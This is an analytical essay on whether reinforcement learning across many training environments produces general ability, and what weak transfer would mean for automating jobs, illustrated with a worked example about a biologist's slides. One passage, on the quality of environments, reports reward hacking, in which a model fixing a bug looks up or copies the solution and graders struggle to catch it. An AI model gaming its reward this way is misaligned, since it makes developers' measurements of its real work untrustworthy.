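*EnvFactory* (2026) reports a shorter curve, with results for 50, 75 and 85 training environments. Scores on unfamiliar tool-use tasks rose at each step for three model sizes. The paper describes diminishing returns because the last step raised scores less than the one before, but the last step added only 10 environments, while the earlier one added 25.

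He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, varied the number of environments, the number of tasks and the number of attempts at each task separately, for models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. They defined the loss as $L = -\log p$, where $p$ is the success rate on held-out tests, and fitted

$$L = K D^{-\alpha} + L_\infty$$

Here $D$ is the quantity they varied and $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain however large $D$ became. A larger $\alpha$ means that the removable part of the loss, $K D^{-\alpha}$, shrinks faster. For the 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and code, their exponents imply the following:

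| What increases | α | Removable loss eliminated by doubling it | Increase needed to halve the removable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 25% | 5.4 times |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 16% | 14 times |
| Attempts per task | 0.11 | 7% | about 550 times |

Suppose a model succeeds 40% of the time, and training on more environments could raise this to at most 60%. If doubling the number of environments three times raised the success rate to 44%, 48% and then 50%, the rate would be levelling off, with no point at which the model suddenly became general.

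The environments behind this table were less varied than the word "environments" suggests. In mathematics and code, all of them were versions of a single Python tool server, with differences such as whether it kept its variables between commands. In other fields, He and colleagues could separate the effect of such structural changes from that of new "worlds", meaning another code repository, app or website. The exponent was 0.44 for new worlds, 0.28 for changes in structure and only 0.07 for new content in the same world, so new worlds helped most. But agents trained on some repositories were tested only on software repair in other repositories, not on a different kind of work such as bookkeeping.

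They used 256 environments as the standard because, in a preliminary test, doubling any of the three quantities from its standard value changed success by less than 2 points. For this narrow kind of variety, most of the benefit apparently came well before the number of environments reached the thousands that Mechanize has in mind.

In other experiments, too, increasing the variety of training data helped more than increasing its quantity. In *DIVE* (2026), spreading 12,000 training examples over four domains instead of one helped more on unfamiliar tasks than quadrupling the number of examples of one kind did. RL's lead over SFT also grew with the number of domains. In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026) trained 849 models on tasks in up to 64 simulated apps. As the number of tasks grew, adding apps became more effective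 than adding tasks in the same apps. They used SFT because RL for every setting would have taken too much compute, so this result may not hold for RL.

Training on more tasks sometimes improves transfer only slightly. *Forge* (2026) describes the benefit of RL on ten kinds of optimization problem instead of three as "striking", but the transfer score rose only from 53.0 to 53.6. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that training on 20,000 synthetic problems in four environments improved mathematics performance more than training on 25,000 real contest problems. The two datasets differ in both the source of the problems and the number of environments, so we can't tell which mattered. In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026), which uses simple control tasks and no language model, increasing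 the number of training tasks from 1 to 1,000 closed about half of the gap in performance on new tasks.

Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* (February 2026) describes the largest publicly known effort to train on many tasks. It attributes most of the model's post-training gains over its predecessor to RL on virtually every task and environment the developers could think of, citing a better average rank on five agent benchmarks as evidence. However, training this broadly leaves few tasks on which to measure transfer.

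More variety within a family of similar tasks seems to improve transfer, although Xi and colleagues saw almost no benefit from a second environment. The broader claim, that training on many tasks produces general ability, remains untested because none of these groups trained on a broad range of work and then tested on an occupation far from the training tasks. The curves don't refute this claim, since they stop at about 2,000 environments and mostly come from small models. An average can also rise smoothly while a particular ability appears quite suddenly, as GPT-2's rough regression did.

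### Can short tasks prepare a model for long ones?

Training a model on thousands of short tasks would be less useful if it still failed at long ones. Patel raised this objection in June 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He cites Amodei's remark in their February interview that a model trained at a short context length (the amount of text it can take into account at once) may perform worse when deployed at a longer one. Patel infers that RL on short tasks doesn't necessarily carry over to long ones, though he says he may be reading too much into the remark, and he asks how it could carry over to building a business.

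Amodei was probably talking only about the length of the context. Patel had asked why models get worse as their context fills up, and Amodei called long context an engineering problem, largely one of storing enough data in the processors' memory. He mentioned neither RL nor the length of tasks. A model can also need a long context for a short task, such as answering one question about a long novel, and an agent that keeps good notes can work for days with a short context. Amodei did concede that models don't automatically handle longer inputs than those they trained on, which is some reason for caution about longer tasks.

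To test directly whether training on short tasks transfers to long ones, researchers could train agents on tasks of up to ten steps and test them on 100-step tasks in the same environment, using a model that already handles long contexts well. Xi and colleagues found that training on easy tasks was nearly as good as training on hard ones, but they allowed at most 20 turns per task.

The same essay contains a better argument, which is that RL needs many attempts from the same starting point, and some tasks don't allow that. A thousand copies of an agent can each repair their own copy of a code repository, but they can't all try the same checkout on Amazon, because Amazon would block them. They also can't fight the same court case or election a thousand times. Patel thinks this is one reason agents have been slow to improve at using computers, even though the results are easy to check. Simulated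 websites can solve that problem, but nobody can build a faithful copy of an election. So however many environments a laboratory has, they will leave out much important work, and a model would have to do that work using what it learned from other tasks.

Amodei had already partly answered Patel, saying that Anthropic sees "substantial generalization" from tasks with checkable results to tasks without them, though he gave no measurements. He also thinks models can learn much of a job from what they read while doing it, since a million-token context holds what a person would need days or weeks to read. He still has doubts about the same kind of work as Patel does, and his examples include planning a mission to Mars and writing a novel.

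### One bit per answer

Toby Ord's objection, in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), is that RL provides little information. In pretraining, the model learns the correct next token after every prediction. Picking one token out of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits ($\log_2 50{,}000 = 15.6$ and $\log_2 100{,}000 = 16.6$). A model that already predicts text well gains less from each token, and Ord estimates the gain at about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining.

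In RL with a right-or-wrong reward, the model writes a whole answer before it learns anything. If it succeeds with probability $p$, the result carries

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. That is 1 bit when $p$ is 50% and 0.29 bits when $p$ is 5%. Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a typical length for a long reasoning answer, and guesses 1 million for an agent task that would take a person about an hour and a half:

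| Training | Tokens written per result | Most bits per result | Most bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, early | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| Pretraining, later | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| RL on long reasoning | 10,000 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| RL on long agent tasks | 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.000001 |

Later pretraining therefore offers up to 30,000 times as much information per token as RL on reasoning, and 3 million times as much as RL on long agent tasks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million scored answers carried at most 5.3 million bits about correctness, or less than a megabyte. By Ord's figures, GPT-4's pretraining supplied nearly four terabytes, from about 10 trillion tokens at 3 bits each.

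Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits and that a model may not use all the information it gets in pretraining, much of which is worthless, such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment. He also notes that partial credit can raise the limit for RL, though not by much. A task graded on ten criteria has 11 possible scores, which carry at most $\log_2 11 \approx 3.5$ bits. Partial credit helps more when a model nearly always fails, which is why Surge AI found it necessary.

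He reconciles the small amount of information with RL's evident success by supposing that RL teaches narrow skills deeply. His examples are DeepMind's game-playing systems. RL on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another, and an agent that could beat anyone at Go couldn't play noughts and crosses. He predicts that as RL takes up more of training, models will less often have abilities that their developers didn't plan.

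The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show that RL can teach only narrow skills. Selecting one habit out of a million takes only 20 bits, whether the habit is useful in one program or in all office work. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made its large gain on the 2024 AIME with less than a megabyte of information, presumably because pretraining had already supplied most of the mathematics. So few bits can't teach a model a large body of new facts, such as a country's tax code. The game-playing systems are also a poor guide to how RL affects language models, because they weren't pretrained on text and so had little general knowledge for RL to draw on.

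In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel sees an advantage in the low figure, since small changes help preserve a model's other abilities. He also describes on-policy self-distillation, which gives a denser training signal. After a long work session, a copy of the model with access to the session acts as teacher, and training moves the original model's prediction for each token closer to the teacher's. This needs no automatic check of the result, but it can only pass on what the teacher has correctly learned from the session.

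### What environments cost and who builds them

Laboratories are paying for training on many tasks, whether or not it produces general ability. According to Barber and Denain, a simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, while one interviewee put a high-quality copy of a product like Slack at around $300,000. A few complex software tasks cost $20,000 each, at least ten times the usual price of a task. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter.

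The sellers of environments include specialized start-ups and older data companies such as Mercor, Surge AI and Turing, which can quickly find experts to write tasks. The buyers are leading and newer laboratories, many of which also build their own to save money and keep their training plans secret. Software companies have an advantage with their own products, and Barber and Denain think some of them partner with laboratories to build environments.

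An environment that only one laboratory may use costs four to five times as much as one that the seller can offer to others. This premium may mean that buyers value the particular skill an environment teaches, and not only the variety it adds. If they wanted only variety, one environment among thousands should be nearly interchangeable with another, and they would have little reason to keep it from competitors. But the premium could equally just compensate the seller for lost sales.

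Mechanize's 10,000 years of tasks would be about 88 million hours, or 11 million tasks of eight hours each. At the usual $200 to $2,000 per task, they would cost roughly $2.2 billion to $22 billion, and tasks that long would probably cost more than average. For comparison, Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. The largest laboratories could perhaps afford the tasks, but only with much cheaper ways of making them. Replication training is attractive because it offers a cheaper way.

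Quality may be a bigger obstacle than price. The people Barber and Denain interviewed worried most about reward hacking. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may look up the solution or find it in a later version of the code, and a grader usually needs many revisions before it catches this. One laboratory researcher said that many website copies are too buggy to be useful. Several interviewees said it is hard to produce more tasks without lowering quality, partly because someone has to check that contractors aren't using a language model to do the work. A bad task also wastes computation, which Mechanize estimates costs about $2,400 per task.

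Language models could make environments much cheaper if they built them reliably. Zeng and colleagues tried this and found that the models wrote ambiguous instructions and checks that failed on unexpected answers, so they wrote all 400 environments themselves. More recent projects rely on models. Szot and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro write their 64 apps, and kept a task only if a reference program could solve it and the check rejected the untouched starting state. A language model also wrote *Agent-World*'s 1,978 environments, but the builders kept any tool that passed more than half of its tests, which is a lenient standard for a tool whose behaviour determines an agent's reward.

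Not everyone who sells training work expects training on many tasks to be enough for general ability. Chetan Rane of Scale AI told Kantrowitz that RL generalizes to some extent but has fundamental limitations. He also said that RL now makes up more than half of his company's training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. He sees models diverging as laboratories concentrate on different customers. If RL on a wide range of tasks already produced general ability, a laboratory's choice of customers should matter less and less to what its models can do. Rane cites no measurements, though, and has a commercial interest in the answer.

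## What limited transfer would mean for automating jobs

If training on many tasks doesn't make a model generally capable, the model will be good at the tasks its developer chose and less dependable at the rest. Some people infer that AI will automate jobs slowly. Patel (2025) makes a similar argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, from three premises: a job consists of many tasks, models stay unreliable at tasks they weren't trained for, and many of those tasks are too local or too rare to be worth training for. These premises imply that most jobs will keep some tasks that need a person.

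Patel's example comes from a dinner conversation. A biologist said her recent work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or just looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel doesn't dispute that, but he objects that nobody gains by building a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, then another for that laboratory's next small task. A human worker learns such tasks from a colleague's explanation or from experience. Patel thinks most jobs involve about a hundred of these tasks a day, and that they change from day to day.

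Trained agents vary in how unreliable they are in unfamiliar settings. Xi and colleagues' agents improved little outside their training environment, but Ivison and colleagues' terminal agent kept at least half of its gain in unfamiliar harnesses.

### A job of twenty steps

A few weak steps can make a model much less likely to complete a job correctly. Suppose a job has 20 steps, all of which have to be right, and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. If errors are independent, the model finishes $0.95^{20}$ = 36% of jobs without a mistake. If the developer never trained the model for three of the steps, and it gets those right only 60% of the time, the figure falls to $0.95^{17} \times 0.6^3$ = 9%. If transfer from other training raises accuracy on those three steps to 80%, the figure is 21%.

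Transfer more than doubles the success rate here, but it can't make this model reliable enough to work unsupervised. Even if the model got each of the 20 steps right 95% of the time, nearly two jobs in three would contain a mistake. It would need 99.5% on every step to finish nine jobs in ten without a mistake.

A similar formula applies to the whole economy. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) considers jobs with $\tau$ core tasks when machines can do a share $\beta$ of all tasks. If tasks are spread over jobs at random, machines can do an entire job with probability $\beta^\tau$. With 20 core tasks, a rise in $\beta$ from 90% to 95% would triple the share of jobs that machines could do entirely, from 12% to 36%. But easily automated tasks cluster in jobs such as data entry. For a given $\beta$, machines could therefore take over more whole jobs than the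 formula implies, while leaving others almost unchanged.

### Checks, retries and redrawn jobs

The 9% is the chance of a perfect result without any help, and few employers would use a model that way. Suppose each step takes a person 15 minutes, so the job takes 300 minutes by hand. The model now attempts every step, and the person spends 3 minutes checking each result and redoes the wrong ones:

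| Model's success on the three untrained steps | Jobs without a mistake if the model works alone | Human time per job with checking and repair |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 9% | 91 minutes |
| 80% | 21% | 82 minutes |
| 95% | 36% | 75 minutes |

From the top row to the bottom, the model succeeds without help four times as often, but human time falls by less than a fifth. In this example, weak transfer makes it much harder to remove the person but only slightly harder to save their time. Even in the top row, one worker can do what used to take three. Jobs can therefore be lost even while people are still needed, though demand for the work may grow as it gets cheaper.

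The result depends on the biologist being able to check the model's work quickly. Checking whether the model has labelled a dot correctly may take her as long as labelling it herself. In that case she should do the three untrained steps herself, and the job takes 109 minutes.

Retries can replace some of the repair work. With three independent attempts at each untrained step and a reliable way to recognise success, the success rate on each of those steps rises from 60% to 93.6%, and the share of jobs the model finishes alone without a mistake rises from 9% to 34%. But the attempts may not be independent, because a model that misreads one laboratory's stain will probably misread it again. Untrained steps are also the least likely to have a reliable automatic check, because a developer could easily have trained the model on a step that had one.

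Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, build retries and checks into a model of a firm. AI carries out a chain of consecutive steps, a worker checks only the final result, and the AI starts again if it is wrong. If one check takes time $t$ and the steps succeed with probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_n$, the expected human time is

$$\frac{t}{q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n}$$

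One of their examples has three steps:

| Step | Time by hand | Time for one check | AI's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each step is assigned separately, the first two are faster by hand and the third is faster with AI, for a total of 35.4 units of time. If AI does all three in a chain, the expected time is 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6 units. The firm should give AI even the step that it usually gets wrong, because a person who took over at that step would first have to do or check the slow step before it.

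So a person doesn't necessarily have to step in partway through a job because AI is weak at one step. But the calculation assumes that attempts fail independently and that the worker notices every failure. The order of the steps also matters. In another example, a firm uses AI for two steps that suit it when they are adjacent, but has people do them when they alternate with difficult steps. Demirer and colleagues find a similar pattern in documented business processes, where AI does a smaller share of the work if the steps that suit it are scattered.

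Over a longer period, a firm can also reorganize its jobs. The three untrained steps make up 15% of the invented job, so one person could do those steps for six or seven former jobs, though this would mean more handovers. According to EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the remaining tasks may expand or new ones may appear once some tasks are gone. If so, crossing automated tasks off a list is a poor way to estimate how much work is left.

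### When training for a task pays

Whether a task is worth training for depends on how much work the training would save. Suppose a technician spends two hours a week identifying macrophages at $40 an hour, or about $4,000 a year, and that preparing the data and training a model costs $50,000. One laboratory would need 12.5 years to recover that, even if the model made no mistakes. If 100 laboratories prepared their slides in exactly the same way and split the cost, each would pay $500 and recover it in under seven weeks.

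Laboratories differ, though, and this is where transfer matters. If training for one laboratory reduces the cost of training for each further one by a share $s$, the average cost for $m$ laboratories is

$$\frac{F\,[1 + (m-1)(1-s)]}{m}$$

where $F$ is the cost for the first. For 100 laboratories:

| Saving on each further laboratory | Average cost | Time to recover it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $50,000 | 12.5 years |
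| 50% | $25,250 | 6.3 years |
| 90% | $5,450 | 1.4 years |
| 100% | $500 | Under seven weeks |

Transfer can therefore be too weak for a model to work in a new laboratory without training, but strong enough to make that training worth paying for. Patel treats the fact that a task is local as a reason not to train for it, but how local it is for this purpose depends on how well training transfers.

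*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) estimates such costs for visual tasks, including the biologist's, to determine which are cost-effective to automate. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* reports that 80% of computer vision tasks were technically feasible to automate. Once the cost of adapting systems to each business is included, only 23% of tasks, weighted by pay, were both feasible and worth automating.

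Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Scale*, estimate that scale explains about 63% of the variation in AI's advantage over human workers across visual tasks. They expect computer vision automation to reach fewer than a quarter of firms by 2035, but those firms would account for 60% of employment. A national chain of laboratories could therefore justify the training long before a single laboratory could.

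These estimates include a fixed cost of adapting a model to each task, which can be modest. The blogger tmychow needed just over a week for the financial autocomplete model described above, and spent much of that time debugging infrastructure that later projects could reuse. If a general model could learn to read a laboratory's slides from a few labelled examples in its prompt, most of the fixed cost would disappear.

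### Which tasks a model can practise cheaply

In November 2025, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, proposed three conditions that a task must meet for a model to practise it. The environment has to be resettable, so a new attempt can start; efficient, so the model can make many attempts; and rewardable, so an automatic process can score each one. The first two match Patel's point in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay that RL needs many attempts from the same starting point. He calls tasks that allow this "grindable".

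| Task | Can restart from the same state | Allows many cheap attempts | Has an automatic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a bug in a code repository | Yes | Yes | Yes, with good tests |
| Ordering from a live online shop | Only in a copy of the site | Only in a copy of the site | Yes |
| Identifying macrophages | Yes | Yes | After an expert has labelled the slides |
| Winning a court case | No | No | After months or years |

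The biologist's task can meet all three of Karpathy's conditions, so the AI researcher at the dinner had a point. The obstacle is that there is too little work to spread the cost over. More customers would solve that problem for the slides, but they would not make a court case repeatable.

In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) used a language model to rate how feasible it would be to train a model by RL for each of 17,951 tasks in O\*NET, a database of US occupations. The language model gave zero to tasks that need a physical body, which were 44% of those it scored, and rated the rest on eight properties, such as how easily a computer could simulate the setting. Data entry keyers, proofreaders and payroll clerks had the highest average scores, at 75 to 76 out of 100. Among tasks that need no body, the most common weaknesses were varied inputs and results that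 are hard to verify.

The ratings barely depended on which of three language models did the scoring. However, the index averages the eight properties, whereas Karpathy's conditions all have to hold. A task with top marks on seven properties but the lowest mark for simulation would score 87.5, above every occupation on the list, even though developers could hardly build an environment for it. The index also assumes that a model has to practise each task directly, so the stronger transfer is, the less useful the index is as a guide to which jobs would change first.

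### Ways around weak transfer

Ashvin Nair worked on o1 and o3 at OpenAI before he joined Cursor. In Latent Space's *[State of RL/Reasoning] IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer* (2025), he agrees that RL can make a model the best in the world at its training tasks but doesn't generalize much beyond them. He concludes that developers should bring economically useful tasks into the training distribution. He wants companies to do this by designing the product and the model together, so that the product captures everything a worker would know and the model learns to use it.

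Nair thinks missing context limits models more than missing intelligence does, and he gave Latent Space his former job at OpenAI as an example. He studied how training settings should change as models grow. He wrote little code, but spent a year running experiments and comparing graphs. A model would need all those results to replace him, but he said they were "just sitting in my head".

His plan suits programming, where most of the relevant information is already in the code, and Cursor sells a product of this kind. It helps less with the macrophages. A company with thousands of customers can train a model on the tasks they have in common, but one laboratory's habits would still be a tiny part of the data.

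Models could also get around weak transfer by learning on the job. Patel argues that if models will soon learn this way, laboratories have no reason to train them on office software now, and if they won't, human-level AI is not close. But laboratories can have good reasons to buy training environments in either case. Teaching a common program once may be more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately, as Patel accepts for browsers and terminals. A laboratory may also want revenue next year, whatever it expects to happen later.

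Some models already learn from use. According to Nair, Cursor updates its autocomplete model about every two hours. But Patel points out that this model learns only which edits users accept, and that it learns this from more than 400 million requests a day. No laboratory will ever produce that much data about its slides. In December 2025, Patel expected human-level learning on the job to take another 5 to 10 years. By June 2026, he had outlined a system for the end of 2027 that would work beside a person for a week, receive a thumbs up or down, and then train on what it learned.

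*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which doing tasks produces data that drive further automation. Automation eventually becomes complete if tasks complement one another, so that a neglected task holds back the rest, and if machines keep improving without limit as data accumulate. Under these conditions, weak transfer would delay automation but not stop it. The second condition is doubtful for rare tasks, which generate little data.

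Patel expects diminishing returns from learning on the job. He writes that the first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal, but he doubts that the millionth would see anything important that the others had missed. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that no predefined set of skills could automate even one job. If a few thousand deployments reveal most of what consulting requires, a developer could train a model for most of it. The two claims are compatible only if the rest is knowledge about particular clients, which is of little use elsewhere.

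Putting instructions and examples in the prompt avoids further training. The laboratory could give the model 20 labelled slides and a page about its stains. This works if people can express what they know and the model has room for it. Patel puts the memory needed at 320 kilobytes per token for Llama 3 70B, an older model, and an hour of video at about a million tokens. At those rates, 1,000 hours of screen recordings, roughly six months of work, would need 320 terabytes. Written notes would need a tiny fraction of that, but they omit whatever nobody thought to write down.

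Some people who expect rapid progress argue instead that narrow RL only has to produce an automated AI researcher, which can then invent a better way to learn. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could discover how to build that ability. But people often build machines that do things they can't do themselves, and parts of AI research are easy to score. His better point is that an AI researcher doesn't need to make PowerPoint slides, so labs that train models to make them can't be relying on this route alone.

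### The economic record of 2026

Patel based his argument that models lacked important abilities partly on the laboratories' revenue. In December 2025 he wrote that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year and that the laboratories' revenue was four orders of magnitude (10,000 times) too low. He exaggerated the gap even then. OpenAI alone had over $20 billion in annualized revenue in 2025 (Sherwood News, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, 2026), and $30 trillion in wages would be about 1,500 times that.

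Revenue has since grown quickly. The Business Times put OpenAI's annualized revenue above $40 billion in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (August 2026). Reuters, citing a single source, put Anthropic's above $65 billion at the end of July in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026). Their combined annualized revenue was therefore more than $100 billion. Patel had expected models to start earning hundreds of billions by 2030, so sales are probably ahead of his forecast, but they are still only about 0.3% of $30 trillion.

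Adoption is growing more slowly. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that adoption among US firms rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census question. Large firms have moved faster. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. AI could still be producing gains that this share doesn't capture, because the effect may have grown within that 37% and competition may pass some of the benefit on to customers.

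Sales are also weak evidence of whether AI is profitable for the companies that sell it. Lenzu (2026) notes in *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* that in the third quarter of 2025, the largest US technology firms for the first time spent more on investment than they earned from operations.

The late-2025 claim that AI's economic impact was small has therefore held up badly if impact is measured by sales, but fairly well if it is measured by customers' profits. Neither result is much evidence about transfer. Sales could have grown because skills transferred better, because laboratories trained models on more kinds of work, or because more customers discovered what models could already do. The sales totals also include programming, which Patel had already named as an exception to his claim that models provided little value.

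### Other reasons for slow effects

Patel rejects the explanation that firms are slow to adopt new technology. He quotes the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled immigrants join the economy immediately and says that human-level AI could do the same. Patel adds that such an AI could read a firm's messages in minutes, and that an employer would know what it was getting because each copy is the same.

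This is a good argument against the view that today's models are as capable as skilled workers and that only habit limits their use. But it doesn't show that weak transfer is the reason models fall short, since poor vision or memory would also make them worse employees. Unlike models, immigrants can also sign contracts, hold licences and answer for their mistakes in court, and firms already know how to employ people on those terms.

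In the biologist's laboratory, several problems could cause the same delay. Transfer may be weak, so that the model reads this laboratory's slides badly even though it reads other laboratories' slides well. Integration may be poor, so that the model could read the slides but has no access to the microscope's images. Liability may be the obstacle, if a qualified person must examine every slide and sign the result anyway. The model may also cost more than paying the technician for two hours a week, or nobody in the laboratory may have thought of trying it. One could test transfer separately by giving the model the images and the laboratory's written guidance, then comparing its answers with an expert's. If the model did well, something other than weak transfer would be causing the delay.

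Evidence supports some of these causes. *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace and the Value of Access* (Hashim, Koşar and Van der Klaauw, 2026) reports from a November 2025 survey that a significant share of US employers provided neither AI tools nor training in them. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* notes that in many studies of single tasks, researchers tell participants to use the tool and teach them how. Ordinary workers may have to work out how to use it for themselves. Legal responsibility could matter most for jobs such as air traffic control, which Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink rate in their index as more trainable than most. Electric power also spread slowly, though it had no problem of transfer. According to Rinehart (2026), American factories began to adopt it in the 1890s and completed the change only in the 1940s.

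AI's slow effects so far are a poor guide to its later ones. In Demirer and colleagues' model, better AI may change little until it makes automating a longer chain of steps worthwhile, and then the firm reorganizes a lot of work at once. Weak transfer could then become a bigger obstacle. If direct training raised the 17 trained steps of the invented job from 95% to 99%, while the other three stayed at 60%, the AI alone would finish only 18% of jobs without a mistake, compared with 82% if all 20 steps were at 99%.
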